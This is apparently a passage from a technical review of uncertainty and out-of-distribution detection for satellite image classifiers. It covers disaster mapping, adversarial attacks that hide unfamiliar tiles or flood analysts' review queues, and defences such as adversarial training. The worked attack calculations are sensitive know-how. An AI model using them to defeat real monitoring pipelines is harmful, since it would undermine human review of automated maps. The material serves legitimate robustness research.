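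A detector can score well by picking up a difference that has no effect on the classifier's accuracy. The blue-band test is the clearest example, because the patches show the same kind of land as before and only the wavelength has changed. It measures whether the network can tell blue from red, not whether it would mislabel a city in the blue band. An AUROC of 1.00 for two floods on different continents could also come from differences in light, season or image processing, or from something that would cause errors in a model that detects buildings.

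The worldwide trial of TARDIS raises the same problem. Ekim and colleagues applied it to a model that outlines farm fields in pairs of Sentinel-2 images, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. The 1,200 unknown images came from random locations on land. The detector tended to flag deserts in Australia, the Sahara and Patagonia, as well as glaciers and polar ice. They attribute this to the training images, which mostly show moist, managed farmland. The flags are a sensible map of where the model lacks training data, but the Sahara has few fields to outline, and a model that labelled a patch of sand as "background" would be right. Sending all such patches to an analyst could take a lot of time and correct few errors.

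There is some evidence that the detector's output is related to errors. The field model tended to do badly in countries where the detector's scores were less clearly skewed towards one end of the scale, such as Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. This compares countries, so it doesn't show that the images flagged within a country were the ones with errors. The method is also fast, at 0.003 seconds per patch, and Ekim and colleagues estimate that it could screen mainland Africa on one GPU in under four hours.

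*OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" test that partly addresses the problem. It counts pictures of known classes as ordinary even when their appearance has changed, so flagging them lowers a detector's score. A satellite version would count the snow-covered wheat field as ordinary and the solar farm as unfamiliar. The test still assumes that the classifier labels the snowy field correctly. A more direct approach is to check whether the flagged images are the ones the model gets wrong.

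### Three warning signals for disaster maps

Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, took this approach with a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data and then adapted to particular tasks. Theirs was trained on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of 250,000 places. They adapted it to outline burn scars, floods and landslides, and counted an image as a failure if the outline's F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly marked pixels, was below 0.6 for burn scars and floods or below 0.5 for landslides.

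SHRUG-FM combines three kinds of warning signal:

- The input signal compares the place with the places in the original training data, using features such as elevation and land cover. It also measures how many training images came from nearby.
- The embedding signal measures how far the image's features lie from 64 typical points, which summarise the features of the training images.
- The task signal is the predictive uncertainty of an ensemble, measured by mutual information and average entropy over the area that the model marks as burnt, flooded or affected by a landslide.

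A decision tree uses these signals to accept the map or send it to an analyst after at most three yes-or-no questions. The researchers trained the tree on images where they knew whether the model had failed. Unlike a single uncertainty score, the tree shows the analyst which signals led to a flag.

The table gives the failure rate among accepted images when the system accepts the best-scoring half and the best-scoring three-quarters of them.

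| Signal | Burn scars, 50% / 75% | Floods, 50% / 75% | Landslides, 50% / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all images) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Average entropy | 0.244 / 0.259 | 0.110 / 0.142 | 0.471 / 0.508 |
| Mutual information | 0.137 / 0.228 | 0.108 / 0.139 | 0.412 / 0.471 |
| Distance to nearest typical point | 0.236 / 0.253 | 0.211 / 0.219 | 0.559 / 0.510 |
| Nearest point relative to the others | 0.183 / 0.203 | 0.228 / 0.223 | 0.529 / 0.569 |
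| SHRUG-FM | 0.090 / 0.223 | 0.107 / 0.149 | 0.425 / 0.471 |

The gain from combining signals is clearest for burn scars. There were 263 test images, so accepting half of them at random would let through about 43 failures. Mutual information reduces this to 18 and SHRUG-FM to 12. SHRUG-FM's figure is uncertain, because its failure rate had a standard deviation of 0.038, or about five images, over 30 training runs. When the system accepts three-quarters of the images, the advantage disappears. SHRUG-FM lets through about 44 failures and mutual information 45, while one of the embedding signals lets through 40.

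For floods and landslides, mutual information alone does about as well as SHRUG-FM at both coverage levels in the table. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues report that SHRUG-FM consistently outperforms single signals, which is true when results are averaged over all coverage levels. But an operator has to choose one level, and at these two the extra signals often add nothing.

Mutual information, which measures predictive uncertainty, has a lower failure rate than either embedding signal in every column of the table except burn scars at 75%. For floods and landslides, the embedding signals are about as good as accepting images at random. They measure how far an image is from the training data, and in these tests images far from it were not especially likely to have poor outlines. The landslide figures are rough because only 68 images were available for testing.

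Other results from the study support this. The trees used mutual information in all 30 runs for all three tasks. Without the uncertainty signals, the AUROC for recognising failed flood maps fell from 0.725 to 0.524. Removing the input features raised the AUROC for burn scars from 0.791 to 0.84, probably because a small tree with little training data picked up chance patterns in them. The researchers kept these features to help analysts understand a flag. Location was informative for floods, where every tree used the number of nearby training images.

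These tests don't show how well the signals would work on a new class. Every image came from the kind of disaster the model had learned to outline. An ensemble that is uncertain about a difficult flood could still be confident about a solar farm that looks like water.

### Uncertainty learned from Earth-observation data

Few developers who adapt a foundation model have the resources to train an ensemble for every task. Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, tested a less demanding method, learning an uncertainty score once and reusing it. They trained a network on labelled images, froze it, and added a small module that predicts from an image's features how large the network's error will be compared with its error on other images. The module then estimates uncertainty for images from other tasks without further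 training.

The researchers trained versions of the model on BigEarthNet (Sentinel-2 tiles of Europe at ten metres per pixel), Flair (aerial images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel) and ImageNet (photographs). To test each version, they matched every image to the one with the most similar features and checked whether the two had similar labels. A useful uncertainty estimate should be high when the labels are not similar. They measured this with a generalised AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

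Uncertainties learned from photographs generally did worse than guessing on satellite and aerial images. The features learned from photographs were about as good as those learned from overhead images for finding similar images, so the failure came from the uncertainty module. A developer who starts from a network trained on everyday photographs could therefore get an accurate land-cover classifier with a misleading uncertainty score. The versions trained on overhead images gave much better uncertainties, even for places missing from their training images. The version trained on images of France gave the best results for trees in Chile and New Zealand, and versions trained only on images of land gave useful uncertainties for debris at sea.

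Resolution had a strong effect. As Kondylatos and colleagues made the Flair images coarser, versions trained on coarser images overtook those trained on finer ones. They conclude that a model should be used at a resolution close to the one it was trained on. If the land-cover operator switched to a satellite with smaller pixels, the uncertainty score could become less reliable even if the classes and the region stayed the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies whether the confidence of such models matches their accuracy after a shift.

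One experiment used tiles discarded from BigEarthNet because of cloud, cloud shadow or snow. The version trained on Flair gave them higher uncertainty than clean tiles at all four network sizes, but the version trained on photographs did not. This suggests a suitable score could flag the snow-covered wheat field. The experiment did not test whether a classifier would have mislabelled the discarded tiles, so it does not show whether flagging them would be worth an analyst's time.

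The researchers also removed the most uncertain images in steps and measured the average error of a separately trained model on the rest. The error generally fell, as it should if the uncertainty is useful. The exception was Flair, where the uncertainty followed the error at the worst pixel of each image but not the average error over all its pixels. Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that one number per image may be unreliable for overhead imagery, where a tile can be mostly easy but contain one difficult patch. Computing an uncertainty for each patch gave plausible maps, with higher values over snow and cloud, but the values did not always match the locations of the errors.

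## Experiments with adversarial images

An attacker can use a program to search for small pixel changes that raise or lower an image's uncertainty. This can bring an unfamiliar image below the threshold. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that rejected 90% of unaltered street-number pictures but only 2% of them after changes of about four brightness levels out of 255.

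Attackers can have different aims, and a detector that resists one kind of attack may fail against another:

- An attacker may want to hide an unfamiliar image. The rule would have flagged a tile of salt ponds, and after the attack it accepts the tile as water.
- An attacker may want to change the label of an ordinary image and keep the confidence high, so that a wheat field goes onto the map as water.
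- An attacker may want to raise the uncertainty of ordinary images, so that wheat fields fill the analyst's queue.

### Attacks that a threshold can catch

A threshold may help against attackers because many adversarial images raise a classifier's uncertainty. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this observation. It combines the disagreement between dropout runs with an estimate of how densely the training images fill the region around an image's features. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) explains that dropout uncertainty should be high for an adversarial image that lies close to the ordinary images but not among them. A network can be confident about adversarial images that lie further away, which the density estimate is meant to catch.

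The detector's AUROC reached at least 0.90 in some cases. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) give figures for the dropout score alone in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set, a threshold on the disagreement caught 96% of adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) report a similar pattern with a newer system, AEGIS. It makes ten copies of each image, with changes such as flips, blur and covered patches, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and features vary between them. A final network uses these measurements to sort images into one clean category and five categories of attack. On small photographs, the average entropy across these categories was 0.23 for clean images and between 1.12 and 1.45 for attacked ones, out of a maximum of ln 6 ≈ 1.79. This entropy measures uncertainty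 about whether and how an image was attacked, whereas the land-cover rule would use uncertainty about what the image shows.

One component of AEGIS caught 89.6% of adversarial images and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean ones. At those rates, if ten of a day's 10,000 tiles were adversarial, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly reject about 380 clean tiles.

In both studies, the attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector. Feinman and colleagues tested images designed to make the network mislabel them. Boughdiri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, but they report no attack on AEGIS itself and list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

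An attack not designed to evade the detector often raises uncertainty because it has to cross the boundary between two labels, such as farmland and water, where both are equally probable. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, stops just past that boundary, where confidence is low. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, and continues after the label has changed. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. Softmax confidence separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.869 for DeepFool, but only 0.436 for PGD.

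Ledda and colleagues observed that, within a single attack, uncertainty rose while the label was changing and then fell as the wrong class's score rose above the others. A threshold can therefore catch attackers who stop early, but an attacker who knows about the threshold has a reason to continue until the uncertainty falls.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested detectors against an attacker who knows about them. They took ten detectors from seven papers, including the one by Feinman and colleagues, and chose an attack objective to suit each detector. Their attacks evaded all ten, with and without full access to the model.

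The attack on the dropout detector aimed to push the average prediction over many dropout runs towards the most likely wrong class. For the average to be close to certainty, nearly every run has to give that class a high probability, so the disagreement between runs disappears. According to Ledda and colleagues, the attack got past the detector on CIFAR-10 in 98% of cases, but it needed notably large changes to the pixels.

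The detector therefore made the attack harder without preventing it. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes detection by density and dropout uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences against this type of attack. A larger change is easier for a person to notice, but the analyst doesn't see the images the rule accepts.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties earlier papers had considered intrinsic to adversarial images are not intrinsic. High uncertainty was a by-product of attacks that only had to change the label. When the objective also includes low uncertainty, the search usually finds images with both a wrong label and low uncertainty.

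### Why tiny changes add up

An attacker can lower the uncertainty because it is a smooth, or nearly smooth, function of the pixel values. With the network's parameters, the attacker can compute in one pass how fast the uncertainty changes with each pixel value, then move every value in the direction that lowers the uncertainty.

Suppose that a tile of salt ponds, which are not in the training data, gets a probability of 0.60 for water, and that the operator accepts only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. A tile of 64 by 64 pixels with three bands has 12,288 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the margin be the logarithm of the odds for the top class, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 at p = 0.60. If gᵢ is the sensitivity of the margin to value i, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the largest possible increase is approximately

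ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₁₂₂₈₈|).

With an average sensitivity of 0.01 and ε = 0.016, or about four levels out of 255, each change moves the margin by only 0.00016 on average, but together they raise it by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.016 ≈ 1.97. The margin rises from 0.41 to 2.37, which raises the confidence from 0.60 to 0.91, and the rule accepts the tile.

Random noise of the same size would have little effect, because most of the effects on the margin would cancel. If each value moved up or down at random, the margin would typically shift by about 0.00016 × √12,288 ≈ 0.018, and the confidence would stay within about half a percentage point of 0.60. A classifier can therefore seem stable in tests with sensor noise and still be fooled by an attack that changes each pixel by no more than the noise did.

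The sensitivity of 0.01 is made up, and real sensitivities change as the image changes. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack, takes one step using only the sensitivities at the starting point. PGD recomputes them after each small step. The same approach works for entropy, energy, mutual information or the Mahalanobis distance if the attacker can compute or approximate the sensitivities.

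*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) gives evidence that a detector is easier to fool when an attacker can alter more pixels. Fort used a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set and the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the original 32 by 32 photographs have to be enlarged first. Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most one level out of 255 lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.931 when applied to the originals before enlargement. The same size of change lowered it to 0.413 when applied to the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many values. An operator who enlarges small tiles before classifying them would therefore be more exposed to someone who can alter the enlarged version than to someone who can alter only the original.

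### Hiding unfamiliar images

Zeng and colleagues tested attacks on unfamiliar images against a deep ensemble and three distance-aware networks (DUQ, DUE and SNGP). Their attack increases the probability of whichever class the model already ranks highest. This requires less change to the image than forcing a label of the attacker's choice, and any confident label is enough to evade the uncertainty threshold. In one example, the attack raised a DUE model's confidence that a picture of the digit 4 showed an aeroplane from about 50% to over 90%.

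The experiments used two pairs of image collections. In the first, the ordinary images were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones were letters. In the second, the ordinary images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the unfamiliar ones were street numbers. The models rejected any image whose label had a confidence below 0.9. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images they rejected, with adversarial changes of up to 0.1 for letters and 0.016 for street numbers. In the last column, the changes could be about four times as large.

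| Method | Letters, unaltered | Letters, attacked | Street numbers, unaltered | Street numbers, attacked | Street numbers, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| Plain ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 39% or 43% | 76% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% | 70% |

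The paper gives two different values for the plain ensemble under the smaller attack on street-number images. Adversarial training means including attacked images in the training set. The bottom row shows results for the stronger of two versions.

The ranking of the methods depends on the images. DUE performed well on street numbers but failed almost completely on letters under the same kind of attack. Testing it only on street numbers would not have revealed this failure. The related method SNGP failed on both. The size of the change to the images also matters. DUQ rejected 72% of street numbers under the smaller attack but only 4% under the larger one.

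The plain ensemble's apparent improvement against larger changes, to 76%, must come from a weakness in the attack. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so the best attack within a larger limit is always at least as good as the best within a smaller one. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best size of change differs between datasets. They also gave the attack only one step against ensembles, but ten against the other methods. A single large step can overshoot, because the sensitivities at the starting point no longer hold where the step ends.

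Using a single-step attack also weakens the evidence for adversarial training. The best result for street numbers under the smaller attack is a drop in the rejection rate from 98% to 90%, but an attack with more steps might have lowered it further. Any rate measured after an attack is only an upper limit on the rate against a better attacker. Zeng and colleagues also report rejection rates only for unfamiliar images. A model that rejects 98% of street numbers may also reject many ordinary photographs, and the operator would need to know how many.

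Ledda and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks against attacks of up to 150 steps. When the attacks changed pixels by up to 8 levels out of 255, the variance between members fell to about one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. On a mixture of 600 ordinary and 900 unfamiliar photographs, strong attacks on the unfamiliar ones made the ensemble reject ordinary images first. Ledda and colleagues call deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested and dropout the most robust. They suggest that more members might help but would require more computation.

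### Detectors that do worse than guessing

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, set the attacker the harder task of making a network give an unfamiliar image a particular label with high confidence. They tested ODIN and a classifier trained to give all labels equal probability on synthetic unfamiliar images. These detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.53 to 1.00, and the networks labelled the images "cat", as the attacker had chosen.

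Unfamiliar images can also be a better starting point for an attacker than ordinary ones. Sehwag and colleagues attacked networks that had been trained to resist attacks, but only with altered versions of ordinary images. They obtained the label they wanted up to four times as often when they started from unfamiliar images.

Better detectors do not necessarily resist attacks better. Fort chose a task on which the best detector was slightly better than people, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with about 0.96. He attacked 128 unfamiliar pictures, changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255:

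| Score | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The relative version subtracts the distance to the training images as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. CLIP matches pictures with text, and its detector used the names of both the familiar and the unfamiliar classes. This detector was the most flexible of the four because it needed only the class names, but it was also the easiest to fool.

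An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images tend to get lower uncertainty scores than ordinary images. Lowering the threshold then mostly adds false alarms, since the attacked images tend to be flagged last. Reversing the rule to flag images with unusually low uncertainty could catch an attack that pushes the score as low as possible, but an attacker who knew about the rule could aim for a typical score instead.

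The detector was also vulnerable when unfamiliar images differed greatly from ordinary ones. Without an attack, street numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 0.994 for the Mahalanobis distance. Under attack, this fell to 0.345, lower than for CIFAR-10. The relative version fell from 0.972 to 0.432, losing most of the advantage it had on the first task.

Fort also averaged the scores of two networks. Under attack, the relative Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.685 for the separate networks and 0.786 for the average. The paper's table lists the ensemble's drop in AUROC as 9 percentage points, but the table's other figures imply 19. Averaging probably helps because one set of pixel changes has to lower both scores. Ensembles did poorly in Ledda and colleagues' tests, but the two results don't conflict, because those tests compared ensembles with dropout,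 while Fort compared an ensemble with its own members. Ledda and colleagues also allowed pixel changes up to eight times as large.

### Relabelling ordinary images

A different test measures how well a detector identifies ordinary images that an attack has altered to change the classifier's label. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier and then applied 16 detectors, so the attacks were not designed to avoid detection. The table shows AUROCs for seven of the detectors with a network trained on ImageNet. PGD and the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

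| Detector | PGD | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.041 | 0.608 | 0.705 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.744 |
| ODIN | 0.009 | 0.655 | 0.726 |
| ReAct | 0.042 | 0.629 | 0.741 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.529 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.651 | 0.733 |

PGD changed the classifier's label for almost every picture, and the attacked pictures then scored as more familiar than nearly all ordinary ones on the logit-based measures. This happened because PGD kept increasing the classifier's error, which usually meant raising the logit of a wrong class far above its normal level. The attack was not set to target the familiarity scores. In the running case, an attacker could therefore defeat the threshold without knowing it existed, by letting a standard attack run.

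The Mahalanobis distance detected PGD images almost perfectly, perhaps because PGD's extreme logits go with features that lie far from every class. It did no better than chance on DeepFool images, whose features lie barely past the decision boundary. Testing against only one of these attacks would therefore greatly overstate or understate how well the method detects adversarial images.

The good result also depends on an attacker who isn't trying to keep the Mahalanobis distance low. Fort's attack on unfamiliar images was designed to keep it low, and reduced its AUROC from 0.980 to 0.413 with much smaller changes. The two studies used different networks and images, but together their results suggest that the distance can be used to detect PGD images only because PGD isn't designed to keep it low.

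Softmax confidence detected DeepFool images much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 0.608. This is probably because the classifier also assigns low confidence to many ordinary ImageNet images, which makes them hard to distinguish from attacked images near a decision boundary. Land-cover mapping might have the same problem when many tiles contain more than one type of land cover.

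Attackers can also try to cause a wrong label while keeping the uncertainty low. Ledda and colleagues describe an earlier attack that raises the confidence in a wrong class above 95% without raising the uncertainty above its level for the original image. An operator who uses a separate uncertainty score alongside the confidence threshold would face this kind of attack.

### Corrupting the uncertainty and flooding the queue

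An attacker can make the review process useless without changing any predicted labels. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made networks more confident about their wrong answers than about their right ones. Very small changes to the pixels severely damaged the uncertainty estimates and left accuracy the same. The attack worked on ImageNet networks using softmax confidence, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and on a network designed to reject uncertain cases.

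Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 tiles, and analysts review the 300 most uncertain ones. If these include 80 of the errors, the 700 accepted labels contain 20 errors and are 97% accurate. If an attack reverses the uncertainty ranking so that the analysts review 300 correct labels, all 100 errors are among the accepted labels, and the accuracy of those labels falls to 86%. The classifier's accuracy on all 1,000 tiles is 90% in both cases, so an operator who monitored only that figure would not notice the attack.

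A simpler attack raises the system's uncertainty about ordinary images. Ledda and colleagues call this an underconfidence attack and give the example of a doctor who has to spend extra time on cases the system would otherwise have handled. Unlike an overconfidence attack, which makes the system's output wrong, this attack makes the system less available.

In principle, raising uncertainty is no harder than lowering it. The wheat field has a confidence of 0.91, or a margin of 2.32. With the sensitivities from the salt-pond example, changes of about five levels out of 255 would bring the margin to zero and the confidence to 0.5, the threshold in the running case. Fort made a small change to the pixels of a crab picture that raised its Mahalanobis distance from about 1,000, typical of ordinary pictures, to about 2,800, typical of unfamiliar ones.

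To flood the analyst's queue, an attacker has to alter many images, while hiding one solar farm takes only one. On the invented day of 10,000 tiles, the middle setting sends 555 to the analyst. Altering 1,000 ordinary tiles would add about 950 flags and lengthen the queue to about 1,500. If the analyst can review only 300 tiles, the altered ones could take up all of those reviews, leaving none for unfamiliar tiles. An operator would notice the longer queue, but the obvious response, raising the threshold, would let more unfamiliar images through.

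There is less evidence for queue flooding than for hiding images. Ledda and colleagues defined the attack but tested only attacks that cause overconfidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) confirms that the earlier work on underconfidence was purely theoretical, and describes later attacks that raise uncertainty. One gives each image a random target confidence. This does less damage, but the spread of confidences looks more natural, so an operator watching for a sudden change in the scores would be less likely to notice the attack.

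Attacking a program that labels every pixel may require a different method. When Ledda and colleagues tried to lower the uncertainty of a program that outlines objects in photographs, the uncertainty stayed high along the edges, where the label changes abruptly. They then made the program assign one class, usually the background, to the whole picture, which removed the edges and made the uncertainty low everywhere. They present this as a preliminary example. A flood map could fail in the same way, by showing no flood anywhere with low uncertainty.

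### What white-box tests assume

Most of these experiments are white-box tests, in which the attacker has the network's parameters, knows how the detector computes its score, can set the exact pixel values the classifier receives, and can take as many steps as the attack needs. Sehwag and colleagues give the usual reason for testing this way, which is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

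A successful white-box attack proves that small changes to an image can defeat the detector, but it doesn't show how often somebody would find and use them. A failed attack proves less, because a better attack might succeed, as Zeng and colleagues' ensemble results illustrate. When a detector is said to have resisted an attack, it helps an operator to know how many steps the attack took and whether it targeted the detector's score.

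For the land-cover map, the hardest assumption to meet is probably access to the pixels. An attacker would have to control the tiles between the satellite and the classifier, for example at a data supplier or in an archive. Someone on the ground can't change every pixel by four levels and would have to alter the scene itself, which is a different kind of attack. The parameters may be easier to get, since many developers start from networks that anyone can download. The experiments used digits, letters and everyday photographs, so their numbers don't apply directly to satellite tiles. The explanation for why small changes add up still holds, because it covers any network with many inputs and a nearly smooth score.

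### Attacks without the model

Some attacks work without access to the network's parameters. An attacker can alter images to fool a different network and hope that they fool the target too. Boughdiri and colleagues tested AEGIS on adversarial images made with two other networks. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for the same kinds of attack on its own classifier. The detector worked reasonably well, but again nobody had designed the images to avoid it. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for particular detectors, and these also succeeded without full access.

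An attacker who can submit images and read the output probabilities can estimate the sensitivities by trial and error. Sehwag and colleagues used this kind of access to attack Clarifai's commercial content moderation service with altered unfamiliar images. The attack shows that a system can be vulnerable even when its owner keeps the model private.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, adjusted a few properties of an unfamiliar image, such as rotation, position and size, or brightness and hue, instead of adding fine pixel noise. Using only the detector's score after each attempt, their program searches for the version rated most familiar. Another variant searches new images produced by a generative model trained on the unfamiliar set.

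The table gives AUROCs for five of the 14 detectors tested, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary set and street numbers as the unfamiliar one. ATOM is a classifier trained on carefully chosen, adversarially altered outliers, and CSI combines several scores on features learned without labels.

| Detector | Unaltered | Rotated, moved or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
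| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The five detectors performed almost identically on unaltered images but very differently under the search. CSI did best under the search, but with pictures of faces as the unfamiliar set, its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.484 on generated images. ATOM resisted small pixel changes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, but reached only 0.616 on generated street numbers. Training against an attacker that made small pixel changes did not make it resistant to more visible ones.

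Yoon and colleagues chose these variations because they are more likely to occur naturally than pixel noise, and they are routine in satellite images. A solar farm can face any direction on a tile, and its colour changes with the sun, the season and the sensor. Some of the images this search finds could therefore reach the operator without an attacker. To use the method deliberately, an attacker needs a numerical score for every attempt. An attacker who sees only the finished map, without the confidences or a record of which tiles went to the analyst, would have much less to guide the search.

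## Defences against attack and how they were tested

A defence of an uncertainty threshold has to keep the uncertainty of an unfamiliar image high even after an attacker has searched for pixel changes that lower it. Researchers have tried retraining the classifier on attacked images, proving a limit on its confidence, averaging over noisy copies of an image, checking whether the label is stable, and testing images in batches. Each method helps against some attacks, but the reported gain depends heavily on the attack used to measure it.

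### What a convincing test requires

Because Carlini and Wagner succeeded against ten detectors, a defence must be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. A test with an attack that doesn't take the detector into account shows only how well the defence works against people who don't know about it.

Even an adaptive attack can fail against a vulnerable defence. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how much the score changes with each pixel value. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, the attack misses harmful changes that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

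Suppose the operator rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255, before classifying the salt-pond tile from the previous section. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the measured sensitivity is zero and a gradient attack fails. But if the attacker moves all 12,288 values by 4 steps in the direction that raises the margin, about 4/17 of them cross a rounding edge, and each jumps by 17 steps. With the same average sensitivity as before, the margin rises by 12,288 × (4/17) × 0.01 × (17/255) ≈ 1.9, as much as it would without rounding. The tile still passes, because rounding hides which direction to move the values but doesn't reduce the effect of moving them.

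If a defence uses rounding, the attacker can compute the sensitivities as if the rounding were not there. If it adds random noise, the attacker can average the sensitivities over many noisy copies. A tester should suspect hidden gradients if an attack does worse when it is allowed to change the pixels more, or if images designed to fool another network work better than images designed for this one.

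### Training on attacked images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, extended outlier exposure to attacked images. Their method, ALOE, trains the network to minimise

average over ordinary images of max [−ln p_y(x + δ)] + λ × average over outliers of max [−(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x + δ)].

Here y is the correct label, K is the number of classes, and each maximum runs over all changes δ of at most ε per pixel value. The first term is the worst classification error near an ordinary image. The second is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability, so it penalises confidence anywhere near an outlier. In the land-cover map, the network would learn to keep the label "farmland" on an altered wheat field and to keep its confidence low on an altered airport. Everett and colleagues' training, by contrast, raises the uncertainty of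 altered ordinary images.

The program can't compute the maxima exactly, so it approximates them with a short PGD attack on every training image. To test the result, Chen and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on the softmax confidence. The attack raised the confidence on unfamiliar images and lowered it on ordinary ones, changing each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. The AUROCs are averages over six collections of unfamiliar images.

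| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Attacked ordinary images only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Attacked ordinary images, unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

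Attacking both kinds of training image gave the best protection on both collections. On CIFAR-10 it had almost no drawback, with label accuracy at 93.9% compared with 94.1% for standard training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%, and detection of unaltered images was worse than with plain outlier exposure.

The miss rates are less encouraging to an operator than the AUROCs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, ALOE missed 5% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 before the attack and 54% after it. On CIFAR-100 the miss rate rose from 62% to 92%. The rates after the attack apply when an attacker alters every image, ordinary or unfamiliar, which is more than most attackers could do.

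The paper's headline gain of 58.4 percentage points compares ALOE combined with ODIN to outlier exposure combined with ODIN. The attack raised plain softmax confidence rather than ODIN's own score, so the figure of 0.927 for ALOE with ODIN may be too favourable. Larger changes also did more damage, though ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was higher at four levels out of 255 (0.755) than at three (0.735). This could mean that the researchers trained a separate network for each limit, or that the attack didn't use the full change allowed.

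ALOE treats an ordinary image with a small alteration as ordinary, so its detector is not supposed to flag a wheat field that an attacker has altered to be classified as water, and the classifier has to resist the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, when images were altered to change their labels, the standard network classified 25% correctly and ALOE classified 84% correctly. The remaining errors would probably go unflagged, because ALOE's rule flagged only 9% of images altered to fool a classifier.

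### Networks trained to protect their labels

Developers have published many networks trained on attacked images, mostly to protect the label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* tests whether this protects the uncertainty too. Its 150-step attacks search for the lowest and highest entropy H that small changes can give each image, and the difference is the uncertainty span:

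span = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ).

A span of zero would mean that the attacker can't change the uncertainty at all. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 networks, on an entropy scale from 0 to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The fifteenth network had the smallest span, 0.15, but it is of a type known for hidden gradients. Direct attacks on it were unreliable, so its best-known test of label accuracy under attack used images designed to fool other networks. The researchers therefore mark its first-place ranking as unreliable too.

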